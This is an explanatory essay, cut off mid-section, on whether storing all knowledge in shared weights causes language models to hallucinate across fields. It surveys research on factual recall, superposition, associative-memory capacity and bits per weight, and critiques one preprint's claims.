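# Does storing all knowledge in the same weights make language models mix up fields and state falsehoods?

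## What is claimed about shared weights and hallucination?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, and repeats. Such models answer questions in many subjects, such as chemistry, law and cookery, but they sometimes make fluent, false statements, which researchers call hallucination. A model stores everything it learned about these subjects in one large collection of numbers, its weights, and the usual design reserves no part of the collection for any one subject. According to one account of hallucination, facts stored together interfere with each other, so that what a model learned about one field corrupts what it states about another.

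The account bundles several claims, and judging them takes some knowledge of how a model stores anything at all.

### Weights and layers

A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and a weight is the strength of one connection (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Large models have billions of weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's output misses its target. They then stay fixed while people use the model. Engineers don't write facts into particular weights, and the model contains no table of facts.

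Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer then changes that vector. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a primer for researchers, gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about a deposit. By the last layer the two vectors are very different, because the neighbouring words have altered them. The same weights can therefore treat one word in two ways, provided the surrounding text shows which meaning applies.

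The operation behind this alteration is attention, the central part of the transformer, the network design that most current models use. At each position the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $i$ up to $t$, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

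$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between token positions. *Sightline* (2026) uses this fact in its method for tracing how data flow through applications based on language models.

A feed-forward layer follows attention and works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a higher dimension, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back to the original size. These layers hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, by Barolo's count. They also seem to hold most of the learned facts, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which bases this on experiments that located and edited single facts inside transformers.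 In this account, attention gathers the words of a question into one vector, and the feed-forward layers supply much of the stored knowledge retrieved using that vector.

A dense model uses every weight to process every token. Many recent models instead use a "mixture of experts", in which a gating network sends each token to a few sub-networks, for example 8 out of 256. This divides the weights, but the gate sorts individual tokens, and calling the sub-networks "experts" does not mean that one holds the chemistry and another the law.

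### From training to text

Pre-training, the first stage of training, fills the weights with general knowledge. The model processes trillions of tokens of text, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In an example of Barolo's, the model gives "participants" a probability of 8% after the words "The study found that". If the text does continue with "participants", the penalty is $-\ln 0.08$, or about 2.5. If the model had given the word 50%, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

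Added up over a whole document $x$, the penalties equal $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}$ stands for the model's probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pre-training minimises as an average over the distribution $p$ from which the training text comes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

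This formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or which field a document belongs to. Truth affects it only to the extent that true sentences are common in the text. A chemistry textbook and a cookbook count toward the same average and adjust the same weights.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same penalty but uses instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early system, used roughly 13,000 such pairs. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model. Methods that use fewer resources, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra matrices beside them. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make answers that people preferred more probable.

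Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Most systems sample instead, using a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If one token has a probability of 8% and another 6%, the first is 1.33 times as likely as the second. At $\tau = 0.5$ that ratio grows to 1.78, and at $\tau = 2$ it shrinks to 1.15. Decoding doesn't change the weights, but it can still produce a falsehood, because sampling sometimes picks a wrong token even when the right one is more probable. We can learn little from such an error about how the model stored the fact.

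### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers have used "hallucination" to mean different things. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source, the common meaning shifted to fluent content that is factually wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

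The shared-weights account concerns hallucinations in this later sense, which are fluent, plausible statements that are false. It covers only those that the model produces from its weights.

Misreading a supplied document is a different failure, because the model needs no stored fact to answer correctly. Liu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a summary stating that a company beat revenue expectations, when the article reported that its revenue of $2.1 billion missed expectations of $2.3 billion. A reply can also contradict a document and still be true, as when a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The benchmark *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen frontier and open models and found that their performance varied sharply by task. The frontier models made almost no errors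 about information directly in view but still erred on questions of memory. Those questions concerned observations that the test itself had shown the model, so the result does not measure how well weights store facts.

Errors repeated from the training text should also be separated from failures of storage. Large bodies of text contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and Kalai and colleagues list their repetition under "garbage in, garbage out". A model that repeats one has stored its text accurately, even though most people would call the false statement a hallucination. Counting these cases as storage failures would overstate what interference explains.

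*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats plain factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and, after the Paris games, it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. Its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. Describing the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed would be a hallucination. This definition suits the shared-weights account fairly well because it isolates errors that were not in the training text. It is harder to apply, because most commercial developers do not publish their training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have been trained on.

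### The claim in Li's preprint

Li (2026) states this account bluntly in *DALM* (short for "domain-algebraic language model"), an April preprint. Li, who works at a company called Deepleap.ai, writes that every large language model compresses a body of human knowledge into one vector of weights, $\theta$, and then samples each token from $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta)$. He argues that the compression discards the boundaries between fields, and that facts about quantum mechanics and cooking, for example, end up in the same weights, influence each other in training and "can contaminate each other during generation".

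His main example is the atom. In quantum physics an atom is an excitation of a field; in John Dalton's chemistry it is an indivisible particle. According to Li, nothing in $\theta$ keeps these statements apart, and only the statistical patterns of the surrounding words distinguish them. When the model writes about quantum mechanics, it therefore uses weights also shaped by text on classical physics, chemistry and cooking. Li calls this "the structural origin of hallucination" and attributes the fault to the compression, not the sampling. The rest of the preprint proposes an architecture that stores each field separately.

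That argument depends heavily on the word "only". Attention uses the surrounding words, and the "bank" example shows that they can separate two meanings. After three paragraphs on Dalton, the context gives good evidence of which atom is being discussed. Contamination requires context to sometimes fail to separate meanings, and Li does not show how often this happens. In a dense model, correct outputs depend on all of $\theta$ just as incorrect ones do, so this dependence cannot establish that contamination occurs.

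Li formally defines "domain leakage" as a model producing a concept from one field while another field is active and no bridge connects the two. This definition does not depend on whether the resulting statement is false. A chemist's term may be correct in an answer about cooking, and a wrong birthday usually involves no second field. Li acknowledges that his proposed system, which rules out leakage in its strictest mode, would still make errors within a field. If so, leakage can be at most one cause of hallucination.

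In the preprint, Li argues for the claim but reports no experiment that tests it. Li describes an evaluation on a database of respiratory diseases, with 1,247 entities in six fields, but leaves it to a later paper. None of the planned measurements would count how many of an ordinary model's false statements came from another field. As independent evidence, Li cites work by the physicists Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. They found a critical level of noise above which such a model loses the class of an image but keeps its smaller features. This finding concerns how noise destroys structure in images and does not show whether a language model confuses facts from different fields.

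Li uses "unstructured compression" to mean the way pre-training packs a large body of text into a smaller set of weights, with no part reserved for any field. This differs from unstructured pruning, in which engineers remove individual weights from a trained model to make it smaller or faster. Engineers also apply quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, after training. Li's claim is about how pre-training stores knowledge, so any damage from pruning or quantization would be little evidence for or against it.

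### Five links that can fail separately

To get from shared weights to false statements across fields, the account has to establish a chain:

1. Storage is limited: the weights can hold only so much information about facts.
2. Facts share weights, so that the same numbers help to produce many unrelated facts. (Superposition, the storage of more features than a model has dimensions, is one proposed form of this.)
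3. Sharing causes interference, meaning that one fact changes how the model stores or recalls another.
4. Interference causes false statements, and does not merely make the model slower to learn or less certain.
5. The interference crosses from one field to another.

Li uses "lossy" to mean that the compression loses the boundaries between fields, which could also happen in a model with plenty of room. His argument therefore does not use the premise of limited storage. That premise belongs in the chain of reasoning because it helps explain why weights are shared, as training with too little space would tend to use each weight several times.

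The same weights may serve two facts well, so sharing weights does not necessarily cause interference. Tokens that appear in similar contexts acquire similar vectors, which is a large part of why a model can handle new sentences. To demonstrate interference, an experimenter has to change one fact, either by training with and without it or by editing it after training, and then measure the effect on another fact. Finding that a shared weight responds to both facts is weaker evidence of interference.

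Even where interference exists, a false answer may have another cause. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the statistics of the training text alone. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors. Their analysis does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and they never mention interference. Hallucination in models with shared weights is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the fourth link. Evidence for that link would be a model that recalled a fact correctly until learning a second fact disturbed it, and then gave a falsehood in its place.

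The last link also depends on where someone draws the boundaries between fields. A model that swaps the birthdays of two chemists has confused two facts within one field. Li files the two atoms under physics and chemistry, but a historian of science could file both under theories of matter, and then confusing them would not cross a boundary. A fair test has to define the fields before anyone looks at the errors. It also has to compare confusion across fields with confusion within a field, because closely related facts share more of their wording and may well be more likely to be confused.

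## How do facts from different fields share the same weights?

A transformer computes each answer from the words of the question, layer by layer, because it has no table of facts to look up. It uses the same weights for many other facts. Whether one fact can interfere with another depends on how this computation works.

### Recall, step by step

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023) traced how facts are recalled in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each prompt contains a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, then switched off parts of the computation to see which parts the answer depended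 on.

The process starts at the last token of the subject, where the vector gathers information about the subject over the early and middle layers. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, and listing the 50 most probable tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the tokens on such lists also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this information comes from feed-forward layers. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut the share of relevant tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

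The model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, so information about the relation and the subject has to reach that position. Information about the relation arrives first, and blocking attention from the last position to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Information about the subject arrives later, in the middle and upper layers, and blocking it lowered that probability by up to 60%.

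Attention then selects the attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer already had the final answer as its top token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was indeed selecting it.

The subject's vector therefore works as a cue. Feed-forward layers respond to it with associated attributes, and attention passes one on. Other facts could intrude at either stage. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's list of attributes included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Such stray associations do no harm unless attention picks one. Attention also stores facts in shared weights. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and Geva and colleagues found pairs of subjects and attributes in the weights of about 150 heads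 in GPT-2. The heads with the most pairs held hundreds each.

### Where the facts are

This account revised an earlier one in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues scrambled the subject's vectors with noise, restored one internal activation at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. Their tracing pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, and they changed individual facts by rewriting weights there. But Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase and others that altering weights in layers where tracing does not locate a fact can also change it. The lesson drawn from this, according to Bau Lab's research summary *Factual Association*, is that several layers and many weights take part in recalling a single fact.

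In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up facts. They limited the study to how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. A stack of five feed-forward layers taken from the model could identify the sport with 86% accuracy, so the researchers had isolated a part of the model that performs the lookup. They still could not attribute the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer, and considered their main goal unmet. They advised treating the early layers as a table that turns a name of several tokens into one informative vector, and studying what later layers do with that vector.

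A newer study, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), qualifies this. The researchers looked for single feed-forward neurons that respond steadily to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the activation of the "Obama" neuron by −3 reduced a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The neurons they picked had this kind of selective effect for 131 of 200 entities. They also replaced the name in the prompt with a placeholder and activated that entity's neuron. On questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was then among the top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron.

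So a famous subject can have something close to an entry point of its own, which would protect it from confusion with other subjects. I would not extend this to obscure subjects, because the test used popular ones. The causal evidence was also weaker in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tried. Reversing a neuron's activation is also a harsher intervention than removing it, since it pushes the subject's vector in the opposite direction. Still, single neurons are more informative than researchers once assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as do sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler features.

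Which parts of a model contribute most to recalling facts also varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports tracing experiments on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers contributed most, as earlier work had found. In models built on Qwen, early attention contributed more. Restoring early attention in these models helped recall greatly, but severing it barely hurt. The researchers concluded that the severing test had not suppressed attention properly, and a third test, which set the outputs of whole blocks of layers to zero, supported the attention finding. The private neurons seem to conflict with this finding because they are feed-forward neurons in the early layers of a Qwen model, but a neuron may be needed to identify a subject even where attention supplies more of the facts.

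*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the final step of recall as a sum of separate contributions. For a prompt of the form "… plays the sport of", some attention heads attend to the athlete and extract that person's attributes, while others attend to the word "sport" and raise the scores of many sports at once. The right answer wins because several contributions support it. Heads that specialise in one kind of attribute also "misfire" when the prompt asks for another kind, adding irrelevant attributes to the total. This could plausibly cause interference, though the other contributions usually outweigh a single misfire.

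### More features than dimensions

A vector with $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions. If a model gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, a width of 1,000 would limit it to 1,000 features. If the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, a high-dimensional space has room for vastly more.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features when most were active at once, but stored more features than they had dimensions when each was rarely active. For example, they arranged five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. Overlap reduces accuracy only when two overlapping features are active together or when one triggers a false response in the other, and this seldom happens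 when features are rare.

Superposition suits facts well because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a model never has to look up Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token. Similarly, few passages need both a fact about enzymes and a fact about maritime law, so training puts little pressure on the model to store them separately. If models store facts in superposition, we should therefore expect a good deal of sharing between fields, most of it harmless.

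The size of the overlaps depends on the model's width. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an overlap of zero on average, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlaps between token vectors in several families of open models. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/d$, as it would for random directions, so doubling the width shrinks a typical overlap by about 30%. These measurements are of token vectors, though, and a subject's vector after several layers could be much closer to its neighbours.

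### Interference in a single matrix

The simplest model of such storage is the linear associative memory, a matrix that returns an answer when multiplied by a cue. Give each of $N$ facts a cue vector $u_i$ and an answer vector $v_i$, all of them random and of length one, and add the pairs together:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i u_i^{\top}$$

No entry of $W$ belongs to any one fact. To recall fact $q$, multiply $W$ by the cue $u_q$, compare the result with every answer vector and choose the answer with the highest score. The score of answer $j$ is

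$$v_j^{\top}Wu_q=\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_j\cdot v_i)(u_i\cdot u_q)$$

For the right answer, $j=q$, the term $i=q$ equals $1\times 1=1$. Nearly all the other terms, for right and wrong answers alike, are products of two random overlaps, each typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so each product is about $1/d$. Positive and negative products partly cancel, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt N/d$ instead of $N/d$. (A wrong answer also has two terms of size $1/\sqrt d$, which matter little when $N$ is much larger than $d$.) The right answer therefore scores about 1, while every wrong answer scores only random noise of about $\sqrt N/d$.

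For recall to work, the right answer, which scores about 1, must outscore every wrong answer. The largest of $N$ random values with typical size $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With $d=1{,}000$, the matrix has a million weights. If it stores $N=10{,}000$ facts, the noise is 0.1 and the strongest wrong answer scores about 0.43, so recall works even though the memory holds ten times as many facts as it has dimensions. With $N=100{,}000$, the noise is 0.32 and most queries return a wrong answer, because the strongest wrong answer scores about 1.5.

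When an overfull memory stores facts as random vectors, every other stored fact is equally likely to be returned by mistake. If 1% of the facts concerned chemistry, about 99% of the errors on chemistry questions would come from outside chemistry. For example, the memory might return a recipe or a statute instead of a boiling point. But DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about Kalai's birthday were all dates. Random noise from all the stored facts cannot by itself explain these errors, although noise among dates alone could, if the relation in the question had first ruled out everything else.

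### One close neighbour

Unlike random cues, some cues in a real model lie close together because names share tokens and subjects share attributes. For example, suppose the earlier memory with 10,000 facts gains one more subject, whose cue has an overlap of 0.7 with the cue in the query. These numbers are chosen for convenience and don't come from a measured model.

The newcomer's answer scores $0.7\times 1=0.7$, plus noise. That is well above the strongest random competitor's 0.43 but still below the correct answer's 1. Now suppose the memory stores the newcomer's fact twice as strongly, by adding its pair to $W$ twice, as might happen with a fact that appears more often in training. Its answer then scores 1.4 and outranks the correct one, an error that the 10,000 unrelated facts together could not cause.

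In this mechanism, the risk of confusing two facts depends on how close their cues are, regardless of field. The newly added fact could be about a colleague of the queried subject or about someone from another profession with nearly the same name. If facts within a field tend to have closer cues, the mechanism will mostly confuse facts within fields, and it will confuse facts across fields where names or phrasing happen to coincide.

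The error is avoidable. Adding up pairs is a crude way to store them, and training can correct the matrix after a mistake. If two cues have an overlap of 0.7, training can match the first answer to the part of the first cue that is perpendicular to the second, which removes the neighbour's contribution. However, that part is shorter than the whole cue, so the matrix must amplify it by $1/\sqrt{1-0.7^2}\approx1.4$, and any noise along that direction grows by the same factor.

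Feed-forward layers have a further advantage over a plain matrix, because they apply a non-linear function. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, proved that one can rewrite such a layer as an associative memory over its stored examples, under a mild condition and after rescaling its internal features. The dot product between two cues gives way to another measure of similarity, $K$. If we call the cue of fact $i$ again $u_i$ and its answer $v_i$, the margin by which the right answer beats a competitor $j$ splits into two parts:

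$$\gamma_{ij}=\underbrace{(v_i-v_j)\cdot v_i\;K(u_i,u_i)}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\neq i}(v_i-v_j)\cdot v_t\;K(u_t,u_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

In the layer Garcia and colleagues constructed, $K$ is approximately the square of the dot product. Squaring nearly eliminates small overlaps, reducing 0.03 to about 0.001, but it reduces an overlap of 0.7 only to 0.49. A neighbour with that larger overlap, stored twice as strongly as the correct fact, would score 0.98, just below the correct fact's score of 1. The non-linearity therefore suppresses interference from unrelated facts far more than interference from close ones. Their bound for arbitrary vectors includes an explicit penalty that reduces the margin when many stored cues resemble each other.

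They also trained a feed-forward layer to store a set of facts, froze it and placed it behind an attention layer. The feed-forward layer stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin rose above zero, but the combined block became reliable only once that margin was clearly larger. Attention delivers a slightly inaccurate cue, which can make a wrong answer score higher than the right one when the margin is small.

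### How many facts fit

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the number of pairs a linear memory can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Storing this many pairs requires overlap, which also causes interference. With perpendicular cues and answers, the same matrix could store only $d$ pairs, or 1,000 in the example above.

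The proof for a linear memory assumes that every cue has its own answer. If many cues share an answer, as when hundreds of athletes all lead to "basketball", the memory's capacity can fall as low as $d$. A non-linear two-layer network does not need this assumption, and the number of facts it can store is also roughly proportional to its number of weights. The same is true of a single-layer transformer, which can store the facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights.

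In a simplified attention model, they proved that training passes through a "hallucination" stage, in which the model answers from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France, it uses only "capital of" and spreads its probability over capitals in general, so its answer is a capital but usually the wrong one. The model has not yet learned how the subject, France, should affect the answer, so it produces a plausible falsehood without any stored fact having been displaced.

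*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved an exact limit for a linear memory with random vectors. As the memory grows, some matrix recalls every fact correctly with high probability if $d^2/(N\ln N)$ is above 2, but no matrix does if it is below 2. The paper also proved that the plain sum of pairs works when the ratio exceeds 8. The sum needs a larger matrix because its noise lowers the scores of some right answers as well as raising the scores of wrong ones.

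In the worked example, the ratio is 10.9 with 10,000 facts and 0.87 with 100,000. The first memory is safe even with the crude rule. Better training would not give the second perfect recall, because it holds more facts than any matrix of that size can separate. The formula puts the limit at about 46,000 facts, but it describes very large memories, and Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction for finite ones.

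A matrix that exceeds this limit can still rank right answers highly, because the limit is for perfect recall, which requires every right answer to beat every competitor. By a second formula in the same work, a suitably trained matrix with $d=1{,}000$ and 100,000 facts could put nearly every right answer in the top 1% of candidates. Later layers of a transformer can use the surrounding text to choose among those candidates, so an overloaded matrix in one layer need not lead to a wrong final answer. These theorems don't establish how many facts real models hold, in bits per weight, which has to be measured.

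### Blended memories

In the memories described so far, a wrong answer has always been another fact's answer. A dense associative memory can return something that nobody stored. An energy function assigns a height to every possible vector, and each stored pattern lies at the bottom of a valley. Recall moves from the cue to the nearest bottom, like a ball rolling downhill.

Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, studied an energy function in which each pattern $\xi_\mu$ exerts a pull only within a fixed radius, $r=\sqrt{2/\beta}$:

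$$E(x)=-\frac1\beta\log\Big(\epsilon+\sum_{\mu}\max\big(0,\,1-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x-\xi_\mu\rVert^2\big)\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how narrow the valleys are, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the energy finite. Where several patterns pull at once, a new valley can form at their average. Suppose two patterns lie on a line at 0 and 1, and each pulls within a radius of 0.8. Neither pattern's pull reaches the other, so both keep their own valleys. Between 0.2 and 0.8 both pull, which creates a third valley at 0.5. At this radius, the third valley is deeper than the original two. Hoover and colleagues call these new valleys "emergent memories" and found settings in which they outnumbered the stored patterns by orders of magnitude.

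Classical associative memories also produce false memories, typically when they hold more patterns than they have capacity for. But emergent memories can appear with just two patterns in any number of dimensions, so interference can create something false even when there is enough storage. The researchers compare this to hallucination, with two or more stored facts interfering and the system settling on a plausible combination that matches none of them.

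The parallel is suggestive, but I think it is weak evidence about language models. The experiments used synthetic data and small image sets, and the effect depends on the energy function. For the more common function, whose retrieval rule resembles the softmax in attention, Hoover and colleagues proved that blends cannot coexist with exact copies of all the originals. With that function, a blend forms when valleys merge, and the merged patterns are lost as separate memories. A language model must also choose an actual token at each step, and no token lies halfway between "Paris" and "Rome". It could produce a blend across several tokens, such as one person's first name followed by another's surname, but that would need a separate test.

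### Do different fields use the same weights?

None of the theory so far says whether texts about law and texts about chemistry activate the same weights in a real model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, measured something close to this in Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers. For each weight $w$ they estimated how much the score of the most probable next token would change if the weight were zero:

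$$A(s,w)\approx\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial D(s,w)}{\partial w}\right|$$

Here $s$ is the input text and $D$ is that token's score before conversion into a probability. Each text gets a list of numbers, one per weight, and the cosine between two lists measures how much the two texts rely on the same weights.

In roughly the first 12 layers, the lists were similar even for texts from different benchmarks. Deeper in the model they diverged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early layers do general work for any input, while some deeper weights serve particular tasks. Three other models, including Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B, followed the same pattern. The averages for layers 20 to 30 of Llama2-7B show how uneven the divergence is:

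| Texts compared with MMLU, a set of exam questions | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Other MMLU questions | 0.70 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.63 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 0.57 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 0.28 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.23 |
| HumanEval (programming tasks) | 0.18 |

The form of the task may well explain much of the similarity in the table, so the gap between programming and exam questions may not reflect partial separation by subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law and chemistry, yet its questions have a similarity of 0.70 to each other. The benchmarks most similar to it are also multiple-choice, though their content is quite different. However, PIQA is multiple-choice too and scores only 0.28. General web text is another reason for caution, because samples of it had a similarity of just 0.14 to one another,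 lower than the similarity between exam questions and programming tasks.

Since $A$ is never negative, even two unrelated lists will usually have a cosine above zero. A cosine of 0.18 also does not mean that the texts share 18% of their weights. Wang and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough.

Their pruning experiment is closer to a causal test. They set half of a model's weights to zero, using one benchmark to decide which weights to keep, and then tested the pruned model. In all three models they tried, choosing weights with MMLU, which has exam questions, gave MMLU scores 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points higher than choosing them with SIQA, which has questions about social situations. So the most important weights differ somewhat between tasks, but a model pruned with SIQA kept most of the MMLU performance of one pruned with MMLU.

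These results make it likely that fields share weights, especially in the early layers, where feed-forward networks fill in the subject's attributes. They provide little evidence about how much sharing remains in later layers. A better measurement would keep the question format fixed by comparing MMLU's law questions with its chemistry questions. Even a high similarity between the two would not show that the fields interfere with each other.

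## Why does limited storage produce confident errors instead of gaps?

In theory, the number of facts a network can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. Several groups have measured how much information trained language models hold per weight.

### Bits per weight

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge models store. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one of 200 cities takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote short biographies containing these five attributes, which carry about 47 bits per person. They trained models from scratch only on these biographies, then calculated the least information each model must have stored to predict the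 attributes as accurately as it did.

When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per weight regardless of depth or width, so a person's attributes took up roughly 24 weights. With 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Models without feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits, which fits the proof by Nichani and colleagues that attention weights can store facts too. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its weights at a time, yet a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

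Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different measure and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation by how much access to the model shortens a string's description. If a string takes 100 bits to write down without the model and 30 bits with it, the model has memorised 70 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

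The two results are compatible. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences that expressed them. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about its data, and with random strings there was nothing else to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight in small transformers that memorised random labels. The number of bits per weight evidently depends on the material and the training, but in all these experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight for factual storage. It also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and others that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

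Whether a model runs short of storage depends on what it has to store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. But Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could retain 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000 of that text. Much of the text is repetitive, so the model doesn't need to retain it all. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their storage was full, then increasingly replaced those details with general patterns.

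### Recognising a fact among plausible falsehoods

A full memory might simply have gaps. The model would know some birthdays and recognise that it did not know the others. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved that, in an idealised setting, the best use of limited memory produces confident errors instead. (This is another Li again.)

They treat factual knowledge as a recognition task. The model is given a very large set of plausible statements, such as every pairing of a person with a possible birthday, of which a few are facts and the rest are false. The facts follow no pattern, so the model can recognise them only by remembering them. For each statement, it returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is a fact. Computer scientists call this membership testing and have studied it since 1970 through the Bloom filter, a compact record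 of a set that never misses a member but sometimes accepts a non-member.

Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's confidence scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on non-facts. Guo and Li proved that, when facts are a vanishingly small share of the candidates, the memory needed per fact is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)=\sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

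They also proved that some memory can come arbitrarily close to this minimum. The divergence is zero if facts and non-facts receive the same mix of scores, which takes no memory. It is infinite if facts receive a score that non-facts never receive.

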